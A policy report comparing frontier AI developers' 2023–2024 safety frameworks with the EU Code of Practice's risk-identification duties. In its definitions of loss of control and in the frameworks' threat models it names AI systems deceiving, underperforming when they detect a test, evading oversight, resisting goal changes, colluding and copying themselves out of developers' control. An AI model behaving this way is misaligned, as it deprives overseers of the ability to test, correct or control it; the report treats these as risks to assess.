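# Frontier AI Developers' 2023–2024 Threat Models and the Risk Identification Duties of the EU Code of Practice

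## What is being compared, and how?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do once a model is capable enough to pose one. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models at or near the most advanced level of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and all three acted voluntarily.

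In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter (here, "the Code") become "Signatories" and commit to identifying their models' large-scale risks and building scenarios for each. Developers had been doing both in some form since 2023. The comparison covers how much of the Code's process was already in their own policies and where the Code goes further.

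### Where the frameworks came from

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including a promise to test whether their models could replicate themselves. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of a fuller policy. METR's essay *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) describes a policy that specifies which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop scaling up until those protections improve. The essay lists five components: limits (observations that would show a model is too dangerous), protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

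ARC Evals hoped such policies would give developers practical experience that regulators could later draw on, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves, a forecast that can be checked against the Code.

Anthropic's policy took effect a week before the essay appeared, but it clearly drew on ARC Evals' work. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as being in the spirit of the framework that ARC Evals was developing, and thanked the group for substantial advice. The British government encouraged companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. In an update for that summit, OpenAI (2023) reported on its White House commitments and on a "Preparedness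 Framework" then in development. OpenAI released the framework in December, and *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes it as another way of meeting the July commitments.

Google DeepMind (2024) published its framework the following May. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025. Two smaller developers wrote shorter policies in 2024: Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and NAVER, a South Korean internet company. The table lists all the policies compared here and the areas of harm each one names.

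| Developer | Policy | Date | Areas of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; autonomy and replication |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research and development |
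| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 | Cyber offence; AI research and development; autonomous replication and adaptation; potentially biological weapons |
| NAVER | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Loss of control; misuse, for example for biochemical weapons |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten | 15 October 2024 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development |

Anthropic rewrote its policy after a year of use, citing the lessons it had learned in that year (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024).

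### How a framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found the same basic structure in all three. The developer first picks a risk domain, a broad area of possible harm such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It then works out threat models within that domain, which describe who or what could cause the harm with an AI model, by what route and with what result. Anthropic's 2023 policy has the fullest definition, under which identifying a threat model means working out "which actors, with what goals, might try to execute what type of attack", along with the vulnerability they would exploit, their methods and targets, and the attack's likelihood and consequences.

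The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. Tests show how close a model is to that threshold.

In Google DeepMind's threat model for biology, for example, a language model could give non-experts detailed instructions for obtaining and using dangerous biological agents, many of which are out of their reach because they lack this knowledge. The company looked for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm this way. It then set a threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, at a model that can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. "Early warning evaluations" are supposed to flag a model before it reaches that threshold. When one does, the company draws up a response plan with two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's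 weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Deployment measures, such as safety training and misuse filters, limit what users can get out of it. If the safeguards are not ready in time, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests.

OpenAI's framework shows most clearly what such a test might look like, though its examples are illustrative and contain no real results. In one example, undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent. The testers compare those who have only a search engine with those who also have a GPT model.

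A model tested at intervals could pass the threshold between two tests. The developers therefore tied their schedules to "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for improvements in training methods. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic also set its tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. Because the buffer is larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that just misses the trigger at one test should still be below the real threshold at the next.

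The thresholds differ in form. OpenAI graded each domain from low to critical and scored every model before and after safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. In 2023, Anthropic used a single scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A model moved up a level if it crossed the threshold for either misuse or autonomy. NAVER's policy fits the pattern of capability thresholds least well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a later edition that covers twelve companies, does not list it among the nine policies that have them.

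These policies cover a narrow class of harms. Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophic risks, which it defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's similar definition covers hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

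### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and NAVER, but not Magic. The three detailed frameworks were already out, with Google DeepMind's published four days earlier, so the commitments cannot have prompted them.

Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies commit to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will consider what a model can do, the context in which it is used, and how well its safeguards work. They will also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. The text doesn't list risk domains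 or give a procedure for finding risks, so each company could decide for itself where to look.

The commitments mention outside input three times. Risk assessments should consider external as well as internal evaluation results, as appropriate. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They will also explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks. A company could meet this last commitment by saying that it involves none of them. In a progress report for the French summit, OpenAI (2025) still relied on its December 2023 framework rather than a new policy written for the occasion.

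### The Code

Independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking wrote the Code. The Commission appointed them as Chairs and Vice-Chairs nine months before publication, and they revised the text over several rounds with comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists. Their statement accompanies the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, giving models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples, but warned that the compute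 threshold could include hundreds of models within a few years. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

The Code uses the term "systemic risk modelling" for what developers call threat modelling, and defines it as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. The drafters acknowledge in the glossary that people often use the two terms interchangeably. They chose "risk" because "threat modelling" in cybersecurity usually means working out how an attacker could compromise a particular computer system. "Risk" also suits harms that need no attacker, such as a model escaping human control, though developers had used "threat model" for those as well. Google DeepMind was already using the term "risk modeling"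 in 2024. Below, "threat model" covers both usages.

### How the comparison works

A published policy is better evidence of what a developer promised than of what it did. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Policies can also understate what developers do. Google DeepMind left chemical, radiological and nuclear risks out of its first set of thresholds, but said in the same document that it was already running evaluations for them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was not yet publishing its first work on biological threat models.

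The baseline is therefore what the five developers had put in writing by the end of 2024, in their policies or in their own published accounts of related work. All three large developers have since revised their frameworks, but they may have done so with the Code or the AI Act in mind. For example, Google DeepMind replaced "powerful capabilities" in its 2024 framework with "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

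Each step of the Code, meaning one thing that a Signatory must do, gets one of three labels:

- New: none of the five developers had committed to the step, reported doing it, or stated an intention to do it.
- Restated: at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had committed to the step or reported doing it, on terms at least as demanding as the Code's.
- Tightened: anything in between.

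A developer's terms are "at least as demanding" as the Code's if they cover as wide a range of risks and models, are as firm, and require the developer to consider or produce as much. An aim or a plan to explore something is less firm than a promise. Methods that the Code lists only as examples do not count as steps, because a Signatory may choose others. Legal force does not affect a step's label, because the AI Act backs every step equally and counting it would turn all the restated steps into tightened ones. The requirement of two companies is a judgement call. One company's practice seems too little to count as common practice, and requiring all three to agree would be a high bar for such new policies.

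Three provisions from outside the Code's risk identification process illustrate the labels. Signatories must run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, such as after a given amount of training compute. This counts as restated because Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to it, although Google DeepMind only "aimed" to keep to its schedule. Signatories must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far, and justify the estimate with its assumptions and uncertainties. This counts as tightened because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised forecasts but not that justification. Signatories must not retaliate against independent evaluators who test a model after release and publish their findings, provided the evaluators keep to certain rules. This counts as new because none of the five developers' policies has a counterpart.

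## What does the Code require a developer to do to identify risks?

Risk identification is Commitment 2 of the Code's ten. It comes before a Signatory analyses its model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides this commitment into two measures. Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory identifies the systemic risks that stem from its model, and under Measure 2.2, it develops scenarios for each of them. The later steps apply to identified risks, so a risk that a Signatory misses at this stage may get little attention afterwards.

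The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as signatories, but not Magic or NAVER. The Future of Life Institute notes that only the English text is official, and some of the duties depend on its exact wording. In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so Signatories must cover everything listed after it. Items listed after "such as" or "e.g." are only examples.

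Under Measure 2.1, Signatories search for systemic risks across five broad types of harm and, regardless of the results, add four risks that the Code specifies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also summarises the measure as two approaches. This report calls the search "open-ended identification" because the Code has no short name for it.

### Compiling a list of candidates

Open-ended identification starts with a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. Signatories base the list on five types of risk, which come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk:

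- risks to public health
- risks to safety
- risks to public security
- risks to fundamental rights
- risks to society as a whole

These types overlap, and few large harms would fall outside all of them. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that Signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. The examples include major accidents, discrimination, and harm to privacy, public mental health, democratic processes, free expression and access to information, economic security, critical infrastructure, the environment and the welfare of non-humans. They also include concentration of power and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

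It is unclear how much "draw upon" requires. A Signatory clearly need not conclude that every example is a systemic risk of its model, but a Signatory that had never considered privacy, say, would struggle to show that it had drawn on the examples.

Three kinds of information go into the list. One is model-independent information, meaning evidence that is not tied to a specific model but can help to assess several. Measure 3.1 gives eight example methods for gathering it:

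- web searches, for instance with open-source intelligence methods
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for instance of what other available models can do
- reviews of training data, for instance for signs of tampering
- reviews of past incidents and incident databases
- forecasts of general trends, for instance in algorithmic efficiency, computing use, data availability and energy use
- expert interviews or panels
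- interviews, surveys or consultations with lay people, for instance on how models affect vulnerable groups

Reviewing training data is an odd item on this list, since training data usually belongs to a particular model. The methods are only examples, so a Signatory may use some of them or choose others, but it must gather such information with a breadth and depth appropriate for the risk.

These requirements are slightly circular. Measure 3.1, which falls under Commitment 3 on analysing risks, is worded as if the Signatory already knows which systemic risk it is researching. But the Signatory needs the information gathered under that measure to identify risks under Measure 2.1. In practice, a Signatory would probably have to search widely first and then research each identified risk in more depth. The Code allows this, since the parts of the analysis may overlap and need repeating.

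Signatories must also consider relevant information about the model and about similar models. A "similar model" is a general-purpose model that the Signatory assumes, based on the public or private information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what the model's setup allows it to do), so a competitor's model can count. The information must include the results of post-market monitoring, such as user feedback or patterns of use in public forums, and what the Signatory knows about serious incidents and near misses. A new model has not yet been on the market, so much of this information will have to come from earlier models and competitors' models.

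The incidents that Signatories must report include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under Commitment 9, Signatories look for relevant information in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also investigate an incident's causes and effects to inform their risk assessments. The Code mentions near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, as an example of data that may belong in a serious incident report. It does not separately require Signatories to report them, and a company may never hear about a competitor's near misses.

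The last kind of information comes from official bodies. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers, and from the AI Act's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. They must also take into account relevant information from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These bodies can send the information to a Signatory directly or publish it. The AI Office can therefore alert every Signatory to a new danger without amending the Code, but a Signatory only has to take the information into account and may still decide that the risk is not systemic. The Scientific Panel is still getting started. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds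 second regular meeting*.

In the Code's recitals, which explain the principles behind the commitments, Signatories also recognise that risk identification should take account of where current adoption rates and research trends are leading.

### Deciding which candidates are systemic

After listing candidate risks, the Signatory analyses their relevant characteristics, such as their nature and sources, to identify which are systemic. Appendix 1.2 divides the "nature" of a risk into three essential and six contributing characteristics.

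The essential characteristics come from the AI Act. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's provider through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

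Under the Act, "impact on the market" can result from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is probably harder to meet. If much weaker models can cause the same harm just as easily, a Signatory has a good argument that the risk is not systemic, however serious the harm. The drafters favored a narrow scope. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they listed several ways for the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models. One was to publish enforcement priorities stating that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

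The contributing characteristics tend to make a risk more systemic. A risk may grow with a model's capabilities or first appear at the frontier, and it may grow with a model's reach. It may materialise too fast for safeguards to keep up, or trigger other systemic risks and chain reactions. The damage may be very hard or impossible to reverse. A small number of actors or events may be able to cause disproportionate harm.

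The Code has no scoring system for these characteristics and sets no minimum number that a risk must have. If the appendix is unclear, Signatories are to interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure carefully and identify different systemic risks.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk, under three headings. The table gives a selection.

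| Kind of source | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (14 listed) | What a model can do | Cyber offence; help with CBRN weapons; manipulation; long-term planning; evading human oversight; automating AI research; controlling physical systems |
| Propensities (10 listed) | How a model tends to behave | Misalignment with human intent or values; discriminatory bias; producing misinformation; disregard for the law; resisting changes to its goals; colluding with other AI systems |
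| Affordances and other sources (13 listed) | A model's configuration, properties and surroundings | Access to tools or infrastructure; release strategy; number of users; vulnerability to theft or to removal of its guardrails; number and motivation of malicious actors |

The lists are not exhaustive. A Signatory that tests a model's abilities would learn about the first row but much less about the other two. For example, a model could pose a greater risk once its provider connects it to critical infrastructure or releases it to many more users, even if its abilities have not changed.

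The Code requires a Signatory to search for systemic risks beyond the four specified risks and to describe the process to the AI Office, but it does not require the search to find any. A Signatory could consider all five types of risk, analyse every candidate and conclude that only those four are systemic. How much the search adds will therefore depend a good deal on how seriously the Signatory takes it and how closely the AI Office checks.

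### The four specified risks

For four risks, Signatories have no such discretion. The drafters arrived at them by considering the same types, characteristics and sources, along with international approaches. Appendix 1.4 defines these "specified systemic risks" as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** risks from enabling CBRN attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve.
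- **Loss of control:** risks that arise when people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems.
- **Cyber offence:** risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure and other critical systems. As with CBRN, this includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing their impact, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.
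- **Harmful manipulation:** risks from enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition singles out conversations over many turns and cases where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

Some of the definitions are broader than their names suggest. CBRN covers accidents as well as attacks. In the definition of loss of control, "deception" includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Automated AI research appears as a possible cause of loss of control, not as a specified risk of its own.

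A Signatory cannot exclude one of the four specified risks because its model seems harmless in that respect. It must take the risk through the rest of the process, and may then find that it is low. The Code also gives Signatories less freedom in deciding whether a specified risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, much like the frameworks' capability thresholds, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For a risk found through open-ended identification, they may use other criteria if tiers are not suitable.

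The list of four risks may change. The European Commission expects the AI Office to review the Code at least every two years, and gives new risks as one possible reason for updating it.

### From scenarios to risk modelling

Measure 2.2 requires Signatories to develop appropriate scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" roughly as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, but the Code sets no minimum number of scenarios. A Signatory that identifies no risks beyond the four the Code specifies must still develop scenarios for those four.

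The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario only as a scenario in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. The Code provides no template and does not require a scenario to name an attacker, a method or a victim. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a threat model was much more specific, covering actors, goals, methods and targets. The Code's open wording does, however, allow scenarios that have no attacker.

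Under Measure 3.3, Signatories must then build on these scenarios to carry out systemic risk modelling, the Code's name for threat modelling. Their methods must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary describes as going beyond accepted best practice. Signatories must also take into account at least the information they gathered while identifying and analysing the risk, including the results of tests on the model.

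Suppose a scenario describes an inexperienced criminal using a model to attack a hospital network. Risk modelling would set out the steps between the first request to the model and the damage at the hospital, and test results could show how much the model helps at each step. The Signatory would then estimate the probability and severity of the harm under Measure 3.4. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". The Code does not clearly distinguish a detailed scenario from simple risk modelling, and a Signatory could reasonably do much of the work for both together.

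Signatories also use their scenarios when they test a model. Testers have to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it tools or training it further, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires testers to be at least as good at this as the malicious actors relevant to the scenario. If those actors can remove a model's safeguards, the testers must be able to as well. A company whose scenarios include only amateurs therefore has a lower standard to meet.

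Signatories also use scenarios to decide whether a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A new model qualifies only if the Signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for it, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and there is no other known reason to expect a material increase in risk. The Signatory is then exempt from several duties for that model, including testing by independent outside evaluators. This gives companies some incentive to write broad scenarios, which are more likely to fit the next model, though the benchmark condition limits that incentive.

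Some risks may appear only during testing. The Code requires evaluations to include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviours, which gives Signatories another chance to notice risks they missed when compiling the list.

### When the process runs

Signatories must go through the full process, from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept them, at least before they place a model on the EU market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a process for every major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one.

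They must run it again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
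- new evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because testing methods have greatly improved

The Signatory must also state in its Model Report which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case. If one of them occurs, the Signatory has reason to rerun the process. If the Signatory triggers the rerun by changing the model, it must finish the rerun before making the change available on the market.

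For its most capable models, a Signatory must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a new run of the full process. The update can be skipped if the model has not changed since the last report, if the Signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

When Signatories repeat an assessment, they may reuse any parts of earlier ones that are still appropriate. If they find the risks unacceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the process, starting with risk identification. Between full assessments, they continue with lighter tests, market monitoring and incident tracking, and the results may show that a deeper assessment is needed. This also applies during development, so a Signatory may have to start the full process well before release.

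### What Signatories must record

The main record is the Model Report, which a Signatory gives the AI Office to document a model's risks and safeguards. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe the results of risk identification and analysis, along with any information relevant to understanding them. At a minimum, the Signatory must describe its process for open-ended identification and the results of its risk modelling, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model. It must also describe the systemic risks it has found, justify those findings, give its estimates, and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks at full abilities. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

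The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If it believes a Signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the decision to accept the risks but does not have to describe how the Signatory identified them. A model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office sees that description. Smaller companies may provide less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary.

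Measure 7.3's list of required report contents expressly mentions the identification process and the results of risk modelling, but not the scenarios that come between them. The list is only a minimum, and the AI Office could argue that the scenarios are "relevant to understanding" the results. A Signatory would also find it hard to explain its risk modelling without describing the scenarios. Still, it could summarise its conclusions and leave out most of the scenarios without breaking any express rule about them. Similarly, the report must describe the identification process, but the Code does not expressly require it to list the candidate risks that the Signatory considered and rejected, or to give the reasons for rejecting them.

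Some of this may be in the records that Signatories keep under Measure 10.1 and give the AI Office on request. They must maintain detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures, and keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Scenarios are not on that list either. But Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and "key decisions" that form part of their risk assessment, and of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or more advanced method. The decision to drop a candidate risk could well count as a key decision. Signatories can keep these additional records in separate places until the AI Office asks for them, and the text gives no retention period for them.

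The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The public gets much less information, because Measure 10.2 requires Signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but it need not explain how the company looked for risks. If the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company need not publish this summary. Outside researchers may therefore learn that a company considers its model's risks acceptable without seeing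 its scenarios or knowing which other risks it considered.

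## How did developers choose their risk domains in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024, developers had no rules for how to look for risks. Each picked its own risk domains and explained the choice briefly, sometimes in a single sentence. Their lists were much alike, but their reasons differed, and some had more to do with how well a company could test for a danger than with how much harm the danger might do.

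### Early dangers that tests could catch

In its first policy, Anthropic named "at least two general sources of catastrophic risk". The first was misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to cause large-scale harm, for example through CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The second was autonomy and replication: because methods for steering AI systems are imperfect, a model that can spread on its own might act against the wishes of its designers and users and cause a catastrophe, even if nobody meant to misuse it.

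Anthropic's policy covered only risks severe enough to cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in direct damage. It described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but outside its scope. Anthropic's other safety work covered misinformation, bias, toxicity and privacy.

A minimum severity like this excludes small harms but does not determine which large ones to focus on. In its discussion of testing, Anthropic said that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive, and that it had decided to concentrate on the potential catastrophes it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable assessments. Because neither criterion concerns the size of the harm, a disaster that would come later, or that nobody knew how to test for, could rank below a smaller one that was expected sooner and could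 be tested for.

Within misuse, Anthropic started with biological weapons, where it had already done some testing. It planned to rank threat models by their likelihood, consequences and how much AI models affect them. It would then work out which abilities would raise the risk unacceptably above the existing baseline, and design tests for those abilities. It warned that experts disagreed at every stage, including about which threat models were right. It also said it would probably revise its two sources of catastrophe as its understanding developed.

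### OpenAI's tripwires

OpenAI (2023) had a more ambitious argument for its four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI chose them in an attempt to find the "minimal set of 'tripwires'" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

A tripwire in this sense is an ability that a catastrophe requires. If every catastrophic scenario requires at least one of four abilities, a developer can monitor those four instead of testing for each scenario. While all four stay low, none of the scenarios should be possible. OpenAI, for example, considered model autonomy a prerequisite for a model to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources, so a test for autonomy could give early warning of all three.

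The argument depends on the claim that every scenario needs one of the four categories. OpenAI did not list the scenarios it had considered or show which tripwire each would trigger, so outsiders had little to check. The categories were also broader than their names suggest. Persuasion included tests for deception and social engineering, and model autonomy included replication, adaptation and AI research.

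OpenAI gave three more reasons for grouping the risks as it did, all of them operational:

- **Elicitation.** Extra training or tailored prompts can bring out more of a model's ability in one domain, so the company would test versions of the model adapted to each category. Abilities may also improve at different rates, and a rise in any one category would be enough to trigger OpenAI's procedures.
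- **Specialist staff.** Experts in each domain could develop its tests and monitoring.
- **Targeted mitigations.** Safeguards for a single domain would reduce the need for broader and more disruptive measures.

OpenAI also wanted a "relatively compact" set, and acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact. These three reasons are sensible, but they would support almost any division of risks. A company that tracked attacks on power grids as a separate category could give them too. Only the tripwire argument explains why OpenAI chose these four categories.

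OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuing process for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning new categories of catastrophic risk. It planned to do this by following research developments and watching for misuse of its models.

### Google DeepMind's paths to harm

Google DeepMind set its thresholds by identifying the main paths to harm in several high-risk domains, and then the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause that harm. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced the policy, instead refers to the minimal level of capabilities a model needs "to play a role in causing such harm". This wording requires less of the model, because a model can play a role in an attack that it could not carry out alone. The actual thresholds are closer to the announcement's wording. For example, both biology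 thresholds describe a model that significantly helps a person develop a biological threat.

Under either wording, the search for paths starts within domains that the company already considers high-risk. The search gives a reason for where to set a biosecurity threshold, but not for including biosecurity and leaving out election interference. Google DeepMind's only stated reason for its choice of domains was that its "initial research" indicated that future models seemed most likely to pose risks in them. "Most likely" implies a comparison with other domains, but the company named none that it had analysed and rejected. Dragan and colleagues wrote that it had based its thresholds on an investigation of four domains, the same four it adopted.

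Google DeepMind called its analyses of all four domains preliminary and listed "greater precision in risk modeling" among its aims for future versions of its framework. In version 3.1, it still derives thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm.

Google DeepMind gave a specific reason for each threshold. In cybersecurity, people with limited expertise can already attack poorly defended organisations, but automation would make such attacks much cheaper and allow them at scale. A model that could rent hardware and use it to run more copies of itself could do harm in many ways without running short of resources. Faster machine learning research does not hurt anyone directly, but Google DeepMind included it because a model that accelerated AI development could put advanced systems in the hands of malicious actors, or help people reach capabilities beyond those in the other thresholds.

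Google DeepMind defined its autonomy domain as the misuse of autonomous models. It left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against people of their own accord, for a later version because protecting against it might need new kinds of tests and controls. It described risks only as "severe", without setting a numerical threshold.

### Magic and NAVER

METR quotes Magic's brief explanation: "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models of concern". Anthropic had introduced its two sources of catastrophe in almost the same words. Magic's four were cyber offence, AI research, autonomous replication and help with biological weapons. It attached "potentially" only to the last, perhaps because programming skill matters a great deal for the other three. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for all four, with expert input, before deploying frontier coding models.

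NAVER adopted its framework on 17 June 2024. In the English version, NAVER (2024) appealed to public concern, writing that the potential harms "that many people voice concern over" broadly fall into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Its main example of misuse was developing biochemical weapons.

Widespread worry about a risk is a good reason to look into it, but weaker evidence that it is among the most urgent. NAVER cited no survey or other measure of what people worried about. It checked its models for some harms that had no category of their own in the framework. In April 2024 it held a public challenge to find flaws in language models across seven areas, including human rights violations, disinformation, and bias and discrimination. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaces the original framework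 and includes a taxonomy of AI risks.

### Where the shared list came from

Four months before Anthropic's policy, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing general-purpose models for nine dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals. They described the list as non-exhaustive. Most of the listed capabilities are useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and a few would help a misaligned model evade human oversight.

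The table shows what became of the nine capabilities in the first versions of the three large developers' frameworks.

| Capability in the 2023 paper | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Part of misuse | Own category | Own domain |
| Weapons acquisition | Part of misuse (CBRN) | Own category (CBRN) | Own domain (biological only) |
| Self-proliferation | Own source of risk | Part of model autonomy | Own domain (autonomy) |
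| AI development | Early guess for a later safety level | Part of model autonomy | Own domain |
| Long-horizon planning | Part of autonomy | Part of model autonomy | Part of autonomy |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Not included | Own category | Not included |
| Deception | Not included | Tests within persuasion | Not included |
| Political strategy | Not included | Not included | Not included |
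| Situational awareness | Not included | Not included | Not included |

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is training, testing or using it. It does little damage by itself, which may be why no company made it a separate risk domain.

Many of the same people worked on the paper and the policies. Christiano had worked with ARC Evals on the framework behind Anthropic's policy. Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the paper, helped write Google DeepMind's framework, and Allan Dafoe, another co-author, helped lead that work. The later policies also drew on the earlier ones. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework and METR's essay, and thanked METR for its expertise.

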